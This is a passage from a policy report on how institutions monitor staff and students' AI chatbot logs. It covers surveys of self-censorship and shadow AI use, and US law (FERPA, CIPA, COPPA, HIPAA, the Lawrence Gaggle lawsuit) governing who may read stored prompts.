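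People may censor themselves even when they are the only ones collecting the record. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lead author, who has a speech impairment and types what he wants to say, saved his everyday conversations for seven months to train an AI model on his style. He began to avoid swearing and certain jokes. No employer was reading the log, although he knew that a model would learn from it and that other people might see the model's suggestions. This is one person's account of himself, but it illustrates Richards's point that a record can change what people say before anybody uses it against them.

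### Prompts that could train a replacement

Employees may also hold back because they fear that a record of good work will make them easier to replace. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Labor as Capital* with 1,039 full-time American workers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For half, the video also explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of employees, for example by studying how the best customer service staff calm angry callers.

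The explanation made people less willing to share what they knew. Almost 10 per cent of the comparison group were unwilling to write detailed documentation of their work for their employer, and the explanation raised that share by 4.3 percentage points. Among people with work-related material in their personal AI prompts, 17.9 per cent of the comparison group would refuse to share any of it with their employer. The explanation raised that share by 6.1 percentage points, although this result is marginally significant. It also appeared to make people more likely to avoid official chat systems and shared folders if their employer monitored them.

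The participants were only saying what they would do. But they also earned money from surveys, and companies can train AI on survey answers too, so the researchers could test a real choice. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that in a later version with 971 participants, Cullen and colleagues offered people a $10 bonus to share the answers they had already given. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

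That effect is much larger than in the earlier version, which simply asked people for permission to use their answers to develop AI. Nearly everyone agreed, and the explanation reduced agreement by only about 3 per cent. The gap between the two results suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the question. Neither result measures how people write prompts at work. Still, people who turn down $10 probably care about how others will use their data.

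Cullen and colleagues argue that withholding knowledge is a rational response. In their model, a worker who reveals expertise helps the firm build an AI that can later do part of the job, which weakens the worker's position in the next wage negotiation. Workers therefore have a reason to withhold some of what they know, even though this makes both the work and the AI worse. If withholding is easy enough, the firm and its workers can all be worse off than they would be without the AI.

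A prompt log contains this kind of expertise. An experienced accountant who explains to an AI tool how to untangle a client's books has in effect written a short training manual. Her concern is that her employer will use the log to automate her work. A credible promise never to do so might address that concern, but promises of accurate classifiers and discreet reviewers wouldn't, because she isn't trying to hide misuse or anything embarrassing.

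### A university chatbot that people trusted more

Some institutional tools do not make people wary. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), Hannig, Trappen and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees of a German university that had introduced its own chatbot in late 2024. The main comparison covers the 116 respondents who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT. They answered the same questions about each on a scale from 1 to 5.

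| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Invented or false answers noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The gap in privacy concerns is very large for a survey of this kind. If people generally assumed that a tool from their own institution exposed them to more scrutiny, privacy concerns should have been higher for the institutional tool, not lower.

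Part of it probably reflects real safeguards. The university collected as little data as it could, kept processing within the European Union and excluded conversations from model training. Most of the 116 used the free version of ChatGPT. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) note in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default and that many struggle to find the opt-out. Anyone worried about OpenAI training on their prompts had good reason to prefer the university's tool.

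Branding may explain some of the rest. The chatbot carried the university's name and colours, but its default model was GPT-4o, the same one that powered ChatGPT at the time. Users still noticed fewer false answers from the university's chatbot. When Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions that invite common misconceptions to both tools, the university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19. With so few questions, that difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to think the university's tool was more truthful. If a familiar logo can make the same model seem more accurate, it could also make it seem more private. Alternatively, people may have noticed more errors in ChatGPT because they used it more often to look things up.

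People who trusted the university most also trusted both tools more, but the gap between the tools was about the same for them as for others. If people were simply extending their trust in the university to its chatbot, the gap should have been widest in this group. However, a sample of 116 could easily miss a modest difference.

Only 21.6 per cent of users answered all five questions about the chatbot correctly, and 14.7 per cent got none right. One question was whether the university had trained the models itself, which it hadn't. But users who knew more gave much the same ratings as those who knew less, so not knowing the facts in this short test doesn't explain the gap.

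The study provides less evidence about whether users understood who at the university could read their conversations. One privacy question was about third parties reading chats, but many people would take "third parties" to mean hackers or technology companies rather than the university's own administrators. A student could sincerely rate the chatbot as private without ever having considered that the IT office might have access.

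The results also come from people who had chosen to use the chatbot, so the main comparison leaves out anyone who avoided it for fear of the university. Hannig and colleagues recruited some participants through the chatbot's own landing page. When they compared people who regularly used only one of the tools, the gap in privacy concerns remained but the gap in trust did not. Real protections against outside companies, together with a reassuring setting, most likely made the chatbot feel safer. The study provides no evidence that users had considered being observed by the university and decided to trust it.

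If users trust an AI tool because they misunderstand who can read the logs, they could suddenly lose that trust after the first disciplinary case based on a prompt log.

### Why people use their own accounts

Even at this university, more people regularly used ChatGPT (333) than the official chatbot (186). As a group, people who used both trusted ChatGPT less than the official chatbot and worried more about its privacy, yet 19 per cent of them opened it several times a day. Habit and convenience probably explain this, and fear of the university's monitoring can't easily explain it. ChatGPT was easy to reach from any device, while the university's chatbot worked only through the internal network and had a monthly usage limit.

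People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study, and ChatGPT for a mixture of work, study and private matters. Some may have wanted to keep private questions from the university, but others may just have thought of its chatbot as a work tool, like a work email address.

Shadow AI also seems common among employees. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, 60 per cent of respondents had work-related information in the prompt history of a personal AI account. The sample came from an online survey panel and 72 per cent managed other people, so the figure may not hold for the whole workforce. It also doesn't show how often people used these accounts or whether their employers had given them an alternative.

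In the comparison group, only 17.9 per cent of those with such material said they would share none of it with their employer. This suggests that most did not choose personal accounts to escape their employer's attention, since many should then have refused to share anything. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone with one embarrassing conversation might still be willing to share the rest.

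Counting the people who use personal accounts doesn't show why they use them. Suppose the payroll officer, whose letter about medical treatment went through her managed account, starts using ChatGPT on her phone. She might not want the university to store her diagnosis. She might not mind that, but not want colleagues to know she needs help with writing. Or she might already have ChatGPT open on the train. In all three cases, she would give the same answer to a survey question about whether she has used a personal account for work, but the university would need to know her reason to respond usefully. Stricter limits on who can read the logs would help in the first case and make little difference in the others.

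Asking people for their reasons would help, but they may not answer honestly. Ling and colleagues, cited by Almog, found that people under-report their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake. Surveys may therefore understate shadow AI, and people may find it easier to call a personal account convenient than to admit embarrassment.

Doctors who are embarrassed to use AI are often right that colleagues will think less of them. In a study by Yang and colleagues, doctors who read descriptions of peers using generative AI rated those peers' clinical skills lower. Reif and colleagues found a similar penalty for AI users in other workplaces. A doctor who reads about such attitudes might switch to a personal account even if the hospital never opened its logs. Monitoring would make that worry worse, because a log would prove what colleagues could otherwise only suspect. Stigma and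 fear of monitoring therefore can't be completely separated, even in principle.

The reason people use personal accounts matters a great deal to an institution deciding how closely to monitor its own AI tool. If they are avoiding the tool out of fear, closer monitoring will lead to fewer problems in the tool's logs but more leaks elsewhere. For some purposes the reason doesn't matter. If a nurse pastes a patient's history into a personal account, the hospital has lost control of the data whether the nurse was frightened, embarrassed or in a hurry.

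### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

The most direct way to test whether being observed changes how people use an AI tool would be to show a randomly chosen group a notice that staff may review their prompts, and compare their use with everyone else's. Nobody appears to have published such a test in a school, a hospital or a firm.

The closest substitute is a very small study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, who gave ten computer science students everyday tasks, such as summarising text and drafting emails, in a copy of ChatGPT's interface. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a message contained details such as a name or a phone number, and offered to remove or disguise them. Students paid little attention to privacy in the first session and did much more to protect the information in the second. But the panel always came second, so practice could explain some of the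 change. The panel also warned students about what they were sharing, not about who might read it, and a researcher recorded their screens in both sessions.

A proper test could take place at a large university or hospital group that was about to introduce a notice anyway. It would assign whole departments at random, because colleagues would tell each other about the notices they saw. One group would keep the existing privacy policy, which mentions monitoring but which few people read. Another would see "Staff may review conversations to detect misuse" at each sign-in. A third would see a notice that also explained the grounds for review, who could carry it out and when the conversations would be deleted. Monitoring would be identical in all three groups, so nobody would have to lie to the participants. After a term, the whole institution could receive whichever notice had worked best.

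Letting people choose whether to take part would spoil the comparison. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that consent to AI training raises a similar problem, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the disclosure itself may alter their behaviour. An ethics committee would therefore have to decide whether the institution, which would see only totals for each department, could include everyone without asking.

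The number of prompts would not be enough. The researchers would need to count at least four things:

- **Misuse that software can recognise reliably,** such as pasted card numbers or patient numbers. A fall would suggest deterrence, provided that people weren't pasting them somewhere else.
- **People who ask at least one personal question,** about health or a dispute at work, for example. Counting people matters because a few frightened users can disappear in a large total of prompts.
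- **Visits to outside AI tools** from the institution's network, along with an anonymous survey about use on people's own phones. An increase would mean that at least some questions had moved.
- **The wording of a set task.** Staff in all three groups could use the tool to draft a complaint about an imaginary bullying manager, and readers who didn't know which notice each person had seen would rate how plainly the draft described the bullying. Software that counted complaints might miss the softened ones.

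The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of users normally ask a personal question during a term and that the notice reduces this to 8 per cent. If researchers assigned people individually, they would need about 3,200 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Assigning whole departments would require more, because colleagues in the same department tend to behave alike. With 50 people in each department and a slight correlation between them (0.01), the figure rises to almost 4,800 per group, or more than 14,000 people in all. A large university system could provide that many, but a single hospital would struggle to.

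## Students: education records, school safety and free expression

The main US federal law on students' records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It applies to public and private schools and universities that receive money through the Department of Education. FERPA mostly controls who may see a student's records and sets almost no limits on what a school may collect. Any limits on monitoring itself therefore have to come from other laws, the Constitution or the school's contract with its AI provider.

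### When a stored chat becomes an education record

FERPA protects "education records", which its regulations define as records that directly relate to a student and are maintained by a school or someone acting for it (U.S. Department of Education, *FERPA*). A prompt log stored under a student's name clearly relates to that student. Its electronic format doesn't exclude it, because the Department's *What is an education record?* includes email and other computer files.

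It is harder to say whether the school "maintains" the log. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Owasso Independent School District No. I–011 v. Falvo* (2002). Kristja Falvo, a mother in Oklahoma, objected to teachers having pupils mark each other's work and call out the scores. The Court held that the marked papers were not education records at that stage, because the pupils handled them for only a few moments. To maintain a record is to preserve or retain it. The Court had in mind a filing cabinet in a records room or a "permanent secure database", kept by a central custodian such as a registrar. It did not decide whether FERPA protects marks on work that students have handed in.

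Under *Owasso*, a stored chat looks more like a record in a permanent database than a quiz on a classmate's desk, because the software saves it automatically and compliance staff can search for it by name. But the Court doubted that Congress wanted to give parents a formal hearing over every spelling test, and students write far more prompts than spelling tests. It is also difficult to call a log permanent if the software deletes it after 30 days. In 2009 a federal court in California relied on *Owasso* to hold that a school's emails about a student counted as education records only if staff had printed them and put them in the student's file.

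Whether a school maintains a chat probably depends on what happens to it. The school doesn't maintain a chat that the tool deletes at the end of the session, but it almost certainly maintains a transcript that a counsellor attaches to a student's file. The status of an unread chat that the school keeps in a log for a year is less clear. Keeping the chat fits the ordinary meaning of "retain", but a court that followed the California decision might find that the school doesn't maintain it.

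### Who can read it without consent

A school normally needs a parent's signed consent before it discloses an education record. The most important exception covers "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest, and an outside company can count as one. The company must do work that the school would otherwise give to employees, and the school must directly control how the company uses and keeps the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose it received them for. This exception allows a provider to store students' chats and a monitoring company's moderators to read them. A provider that used the chats to develop its own products would have trouble meeting these conditions.

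The exception is loose for a school's own staff, because the school decides which of them have a legitimate interest. It must publish its criteria once a year and take reasonable steps to keep everyone else out. FERPA also requires schools to list the people who request or receive a student's records, but the list doesn't have to include school officials. A parent who inspected it might therefore not learn that a teacher or moderator had read a chat.

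Another exception applies in emergencies. If a school identifies an "articulable and significant threat" to anyone's health or safety, it may, but doesn't have to, give information to the police or anyone else who needs it to protect the people at risk. It must then record what the threat was and who received the information. The Department of Education will not overrule the school's decision if it had a rational basis at the time, which gives schools a lot of room for honest mistakes, including those caused by false positives.

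### Rights that nobody can sue over

Parents may inspect their child's education records, and the school must let them do so within 45 days of a request. It must also answer reasonable requests to explain the records, which could include questions about why software flagged a conversation. Once someone has asked to see a record, the school may not destroy it.

Parents who think a record is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the student's privacy can ask the school to amend it. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome, and they may bring a lawyer. If they lose, they can add a statement that the school must keep and disclose with the record. This procedure is better suited to correcting a mistaken flag than to removing an embarrassing chat. Parents could challenge a "suicide risk" label on an essay about Sylvia Plath as misleading.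 If the record is an accurate transcript of what a student typed, they would have to argue that keeping it violates the student's privacy.

All these rights transfer to the student at 18, or on starting college at any age.

However, families can't sue a school under FERPA's confidentiality rules, even if it breaks them. The Supreme Court decided this in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), reproduced by FindLaw. A university employee had overheard a rumour of sexual misconduct by a student who planned to become a teacher. She investigated and gave his name to the state agency that certified teachers, which he learned only months later. Before the Supreme Court ruled, a jury had awarded him $1,155,000, including $450,000 for the breach of FERPA.

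The Supreme Court rejected the FERPA claim, reasoning that Congress had written the confidentiality rules as instructions to the Secretary of Education about which schools to fund and had not given individual students a right to enforce them. The rules also concern a school's "policy or practice", so a single leak may not breach them. A family can complain to the Department, which can investigate and tell the school what to change. The Department can end funding only if the school is not substantially complying and won't comply voluntarily. Students can still sue under other laws, as this one did under Washington state contract and tort law.

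### Why schools monitor

Some schools believe that federal law requires them to monitor students online. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) requires schools that accept certain federal subsidies for internet access to filter out obscene and other harmful images and to adopt a safety policy that includes monitoring what minors do online. Amy Bennett, chief of staff at the monitoring company Lightspeed, cited CIPA in response to an article from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. She said monitoring activity on district devices was "required by federal law".

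The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires schools to monitor children's internet use, but it also says that nothing in it requires them to track the internet use of any identifiable person. Congress did not define monitoring, and a teacher walking round the room looking at screens arguably does it. CIPA therefore gives schools good reason to supervise children online, but it doesn't clearly require software that reads every document and conversation and reports pupils by name.

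A better argument for monitoring is that schools have a duty to look after children. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who learn that a pupil intends to commit suicide must take reasonable steps to prevent it, which may include warning a parent. AI tools make schools more likely to learn of such intentions. Khan Academy, an education charity, built its tutoring chatbot Khanmigo to detect signs of self-harm. Cahn and Sriram's *Will AI be monitoring kids in their classrooms?* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the charity wanted to alert "the adults in their life" when students mentioned hurting themselves or someone else.

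It seems reasonable for a school to search students' chatbot conversations for signs of serious danger and have a trained person respond. A school that gives teenagers a friendly chatbot should expect some of them to confide in it, and few parents would forgive a school that stored a child's plea for help and never read it. Children also can't judge risks to themselves as well as adults can. But these reasons don't support collecting students' views on religion or the principal.

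### Younger children and state law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts what companies may collect from children under 13, usually by requiring a parent's consent. The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written retention policy. They also need separate consent to share the data with third parties unless sharing it is integral to the service, and the commission said that sharing it to train AI is not integral.

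Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the Federal Trade Commission has long allowed schools to consent to data collection on parents' behalf when a company uses the data only for education. It proposed writing this into the amended COPPA rule but left it out of the final version. COPPA regulates companies rather than schools, so it doesn't stop a principal from reading a nine-year-old's chats with an AI tool.

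State student-privacy laws mostly restrict companies too. California's 2014 law, which many other states have imitated, bars education companies from selling students' information or using it for targeted advertising. Minnesota's 2022 law also restricts monitoring itself. Schools and providers may not monitor keystrokes or browsing on school-issued devices except for listed reasons, such as an imminent threat to life. After using that exception, they must notify the student or a parent within 72 hours, or once it is safe. But another exception allows monitoring that a school needs to qualify for the internet subsidies covered by CIPA. The law's effect therefore depends partly on how much monitoring CIPA requires.

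### Searches and speech in public schools

The Constitution limits public schools but not private ones. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), a teacher reported a 14-year-old for smoking, and an assistant vice-principal searched her handbag and found marijuana and signs that she was selling it. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies to school staff. They don't need a warrant, but they do need reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will turn up evidence of wrongdoing. The search must not be too intrusive, given the student's age and sex and the seriousness of the offence.

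Scanning software is hard to justify under this test because it reads every student's work, whether or not anyone suspects them. A school might answer that scanning isn't a search, since the school owns the account and tells students that it monitors them. If a court rejected that argument, the school could cite two later decisions, from 1995 and 2002, that allowed drug tests without individual suspicion for school athletes and then for students in other competitive activities. But those students had chosen to take part, whereas a student can't easily refuse an account they need for homework. The schools in those cases also kept the test results from the police, so a district that passes flags to officers would find it harder to rely on them.

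The First Amendment protects students' speech, though less strongly at school than elsewhere. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), a school suspended a girl from the junior cheerleading squad for a year because she had posted a vulgar complaint on Snapchat after failing to make the senior squad. She had posted it off campus at the weekend, and the Supreme Court ruled for her. It reasoned that parents, not schools, are normally responsible for children outside school, and that students could have nowhere to say some things if schools policed their speech both on and off campus. It added that schools have an interest in protecting unpopular opinions. In *N.S. v. Albuquerque Public Schools Board of Education* (FindLaw), a federal court in New Mexico likewise protected "puerile and profane" Snapchat messages that a student had sent off campus.

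*Mahanoy* leaves unclear how far schools may regulate students' off-campus use of school AI tools. The Court said that schools may still act against serious bullying and threats off campus, and against breaches of rules on the use of computers. A student who uses a school-managed account at home at night is off campus but on the school's system. The case also concerned punishment, so it does not establish that a school violates the First Amendment merely by reading what a student wrote.

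### The student journalists of Lawrence, Kansas

A trial in Kansas may soon test some of these arguments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that the school district in Lawrence signed a $162,000 contract for Gaggle, the software that wrongly flagged a photography class's work as nudity. Editors of *The Budget*, the newspaper at Lawrence High School, objected that the software gave the district access to reporters' notes, drafts and unpublished pictures. A newspaper that may need to criticise administrators has reason to keep such material from them. The students based their objection on the First Amendment and on Kansas laws that protect journalists and student publications, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025).

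Administrators agreed in 2024 to exempt the journalists. EFF welcomed this as a tangible win, but the students now allege that the district never honoured the exemption, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). The school board renewed the contract in July 2024, even though the students' lawyer had demanded in a letter that the district stop, according to the newspaper's own account (LHS Budget, 2025).

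Nine current and former Lawrence students sued in August 2025. They argue that constant scanning without suspicion is an unreasonable search, and that flagging and removing their work violates freedom of speech and of the press. The plaintiffs who lost *Clapper v. Amnesty International* could not show that the government had ever watched them. The Lawrence students are in a stronger position in this respect because they can point to particular files that the software flagged or removed.

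The district says it needs such software to comply with CIPA and keep students safe. It also tried to end much of the case by telling the court it no longer used Gaggle. It had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a school board vote. But Judge Kathryn Vratil wrote that, apart from changing products, the district had not "ceased or altered" the conduct the students objected to, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*.

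That ruling, in spring 2026, let the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue but removed the school board and two administrators from the case. Vratil also dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because the district no longer monitors them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). Losing this claim at graduation is a serious obstacle for students generally, because most have about four years at a high school and the Lawrence case has already lasted more than one.

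So far the students have won mainly on access to public records. In October 2025 they asked for documents about the switch to ManagedMethods. The district sought almost $13,000 to process the requests and then failed to answer properly. Vratil found that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. In July 2026 she ordered it to pay $113,480 in legal fees and costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, 2026). That is about 70 per cent of the price of the Gaggle contract. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

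The Knight Institute also sued the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas after the district refused its request to disclose which words and websites its software monitors or blocks. The district cites an exemption for computer security. The institute replies that the district has not explained how disclosure would endanger its network.

A published list of trigger words would help students evade the software, even if it didn't help anyone break into the network. But districts can add their own words and sites to a company's standard list, and without some disclosure parents can't tell whether the software looks for suicide notes or for discussion of race and sexuality. The institute cites records that EFF obtained from other schools, showing that software flagged visits to the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*. A district could disclose its categories, and how many flags each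 produces, without publishing every word.

### What Microsoft promised the teachers' union

Some protections now come from a contract. On 7 September 2026 Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The academy belongs to the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, although Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic paid $23 million to launch it. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called in April for a moratorium on AI in schools.

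The agreement avoids the uncertainty over *Owasso* by defining student data to include prompts, the tool's answers and metadata linked to a student. Microsoft may not sell this data, use it for advertising or train AI models on it. It may not log keystrokes or build long-term profiles of students unless the school approves in writing. When a school deletes data, Microsoft must erase it from active systems within 180 days, with exceptions such as legal holds. A district that adds the terms to its contract can cancel if Microsoft fails to fix a serious breach, and can seek damages. These remedies belong to the district, not the student, and FERPA gives families no comparable remedy.

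Under the terms, Microsoft may process chats to detect self-harm, grooming, bullying, threats of violence and security problems, and may use them to improve the classifiers that do this. It must use as little data as it reasonably can and keep it no longer than necessary. A safety feature may not take action with consequences outside the system unless a person reviews the action or the school has approved the controls. A school could therefore apparently approve automatic alerts to people outside the school.

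Other limits are more serious:

- **The agreement places no duties on schools.** The academy will teach educators not to use AI to discipline students automatically or assess their emotions, but a district that signs up doesn't have to change how it reads or uses chats.
- **It covers only products designed mainly for education.** General workplace assistants fall outside it even when schools buy them, which may exclude the ordinary version of Copilot.
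- **It is temporary.** The main commitments last two years unless both sides renew them, and Microsoft can withdraw with 60 days' notice, although the ban on training survives.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the standards would apply from 1 November to every school with a Microsoft contract, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). But the text only requires Microsoft to offer the terms to districts that ask for them. K-12 Dive also describes the terms as available and reports that districts can add them without renegotiating. A parent would therefore need to ask whether the district has added the terms.

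Josh Golin, who runs the children's safety group Fairplay, called the protections meaningful but worried that schools would treat good privacy terms as proof that they should use the product. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts, had suspended much of their students' use of AI for a year just before Microsoft signed. OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing similar terms with the union, but Google, the dominant supplier of technology to American schools, had not said whether it would offer them.

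### A 15-year-old confides in the school's chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old at a public high school tells the school's chatbot that he is gay and feels hopeless. He has not come out to his parents and fears their reaction. The school keeps chats for a year, and its software flags this one for possible self-harm.

The provider and the monitoring company may read the chat if they meet the conditions for school officials. A counsellor, who has a legitimate interest, may also read it. The student's maths teacher probably doesn't have such an interest, unless the school has defined the term very broadly. The word "hopeless" is a fair reason for a counsellor to check on the student, but the word "gay" is not. Cahn and Sriram cite reporting by Education Week that Gaggle used to flag students just for writing "gay" in an email or file.

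The school could tell the police or a crisis team if it identified a significant threat. A single mention of hopelessness, with no plan or intention, is weak evidence of such a threat, and a counsellor would learn much more by speaking to the student first. If the school called the police anyway, the Department of Education would ask only whether the decision had a rational basis.

The student's parents have the strongest claim to see the chat. If it is an education record, they can demand to inspect it, and FERPA has no exception for information about sexual orientation. If he named a boyfriend at the same school, they could see only the information about their own son. A counsellor's notes are exempt if they are kept as a memory aid and shown to nobody else, but a stored chat that a provider and other staff can open is not. He would therefore have had more privacy from his parents if he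 had spoken to the counsellor in person.

FERPA doesn't require the school to volunteer any of this to his parents, but state law might. A 2022 Florida law requires schools to have procedures for telling parents about changes in the services or monitoring a child receives for mental or emotional health. A 2024 California law bars districts from making staff disclose a pupil's sexual orientation without the pupil's consent, unless another law requires it. If the counsellor believed he was suicidal, the reasoning in *Eisel* would support warning his parents. The counsellor could tell them he was in danger without saying he was gay, but they could then ask to see the chat.

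Federal pressure may also lead schools to tell parents more than FERPA requires. The Justice Department is suing the public schools of Kansas City, Kansas, over their policies for transgender students, after a threat to withhold federal funds, according to The Lawrence Times' *Justice Department sues Kansas City, Kansas, Public Schools over transgender policies* (2026). The department argues that following those policies without telling parents violates FERPA, Education Week (2026) reports. The case concerns gender identity rather than sexual orientation, and the regulations provide for parents' access on request. But a cautious administrator might not want to rely on those distinctions with the district's funding at stake.

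At 15, the student has no right under FERPA to inspect the chat, correct the flag or complain to the Department, because those rights belong to his parents. His constitutional protection is uncertain. In 2000, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a police officer had violated an 18-year-old's right to privacy by threatening to tell his grandfather that he was gay. The young man killed himself after the threat. But in 2013, a federal appeals court in New Orleans found no clearly established right that barred school staff from discussing a student's sexual orientation with her mother.

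The school could protect the student better by keeping fewer records. FERPA lets a school delete a chat that nobody has asked to see, unless another law or a legal hold requires the school to keep it. If the school deleted unflagged chats after a few days, and the counsellor recorded only what the response required, his parents would have much less to find. The school would also have less evidence if it later had to show what it had known, which is a serious drawback in a case about suicide.

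If he is 19 and types the same words into a university's chatbot, he, rather than his parents, has the right to inspect the record, seek its amendment and complain to the Department. His parents can't demand to see the chat, but the university may show it to them without his consent in an emergency or if they claim him as a dependant for tax. CIPA's monitoring requirement does not apply to the university, and different rules cover records of his treatment at a campus clinic.

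Campus police could receive the chat in an emergency, and it would still be an education record once they had it. But FERPA doesn't protect records that the police unit creates and keeps for law enforcement, such as an officer's report of a visit to the student's room. The Fourth Amendment would apply if the university were public, perhaps more strictly than at a high school, since the student is an adult and the university is not standing in for his parents. At a private university, the amendment would not apply to a search by ordinary staff, and the student would depend mostly on FERPA, state law and whatever the university had promised about reading students' chats.

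## Patients and clinicians: what HIPAA requires of AI logs

When a nurse asks a hospital's AI tool to summarise a patient's history, the prompt log records both the patient's illness and the nurse's own words. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US federal law on medical privacy, protects the patient but not the nurse. Its main effect on clinicians is to give the hospital a reason to monitor them more, because the hospital must be able to find out who used a patient's information.

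HIPAA covers health plans, most hospitals, clinics and doctors, and the companies that handle patients' information for them. Its Privacy Rule limits who may use or disclose the information and why. Its Security Rule sets out how they must protect information in electronic form, including in prompt logs. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces both.

### Which prompts the law protects

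Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the legal definition of health information that can identify someone. The definition covers information that a health care organisation or employer created or received, that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care, and that identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis for believing it could be used to identify them. A discharge letter that a nurse pastes into an AI tool is protected, unlike a question about the usual dose of a drug. The letter may still be protected after the patient's name is deleted if other details could identify them, such as having had the only heart transplant in their town.

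Staff use the same tool for prompts that describe patients and prompts that don't, and software can't reliably tell them apart. A hospital will therefore probably have to protect the whole log as if every prompt described a patient.

The Privacy Rule generally gives sensitive information no extra protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), so a prompt about an HIV test is treated like one about a sprained ankle. The main exception is psychotherapy notes, which therapists store separately and which usually require the patient's written authorisation before disclosure. If a therapist asked an AI tool to tidy up such notes, a copy might end up in a log that compliance staff can search, and it would be hard to argue that the copy was still stored separately.

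### Contracts with AI providers

Under HIPAA, a company that stores or processes patients' information for a hospital is a "business associate". The eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the government's online text of the Security Rule, requires the hospital to have a written contract with the company. In the contract, the company must agree to follow the rule, make its subcontractors do the same and report any security incident it discovers. This applies to both AI providers and monitoring companies, so a hospital that sent its prompt logs to three outside companies for scanning would need a contract with each.

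A hospital's contract with a company can't, with narrow exceptions, let the company use patients' information in ways that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital. Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024) explains that, without a patient's authorisation, a hospital may use the information only for treatment, payment, its own operations or a purpose on the rule's list of exceptions. OpenAI tells users of managed accounts, including healthcare accounts, that their administrator may be able to share their data to improve OpenAI's models. Improving a company's products is not obviously one of the permitted purposes, so a hospital administrator shouldn't treat this sharing as an ordinary setting.

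A doctor's personal ChatGPT account is not normally covered by such a contract, so pasting an identifiable patient's history into it will usually violate HIPAA, even if nobody at OpenAI reads it. Hospitals therefore have a much stronger reason than most employers to block such pastes on their computers.

### Recording activity without recording every word

The Security Rule requires hospitals to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use patients' electronic information. An AI tool that clinicians use with patient data therefore needs some kind of log. Each user must also have a unique name or number, so staff on a ward can't share one anonymous account.

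The rule doesn't specify what the log must contain. HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) description of audit logs as records of events. A list of events such as signing in, opening a patient's file or exporting a document is metadata. A hospital could probably comply without storing every prompt if the metadata were detailed enough for it to examine what people had done. But a full log would help the hospital answer more questions after a suspected leak.

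| Question | Log of events only | Log of full text |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the tool, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Which patient's file did the tool open? | Yes, if the log records file names | Usually |
| What did the clinician type or paste? | No | Yes |
| Did the clinician have a good reason? | Rarely clear | Sometimes clear |
| What would a thief get? | Names, times and file names | Patients' histories |

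The rule also doesn't say how long to keep a log. Its six-year retention period covers written policies and actions that the hospital must document, such as its response to a security incident. It doesn't require the hospital to keep every prompt that long. A hospital could delete ordinary prompts after 30 days and still keep its report on a nurse who pasted a patient list into the wrong chatbot. The report wouldn't need to include the list.

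The Security Rule also requires hospitals to have procedures for regularly reviewing these records, so a hospital can't promise, as a university can, to leave its logs closed unless somebody complains. The rule doesn't define "regularly" or require anyone to read conversations. Software could first check the metadata for unusual activity, and a person could then open only the conversations that needed an explanation.

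A hospital must apply "appropriate sanctions" to staff who break its security policies, which leaves room for leniency. A warning might be appropriate for a first careless paste, especially since an email stopped most repeat snooping in the hospital trial. But HIPAA gives clinicians no right to a hearing or to correct a mistaken flag, whereas FERPA gives parents similar rights. Any such protection has to come from employment law, a union agreement or the hospital's own procedures.

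These rules describe what hospitals must do. They don't show how often hospitals actually read prompts or whether clinicians type differently as a result.

### A second store of patients' secrets

A full log helps investigators, but it also copies information from the medical record into a place where different people can read it. If 2,000 clinicians each type five prompts a day containing patients' details, the log will hold 300,000 of these prompts at any time if the hospital keeps them for 30 days, and 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year.

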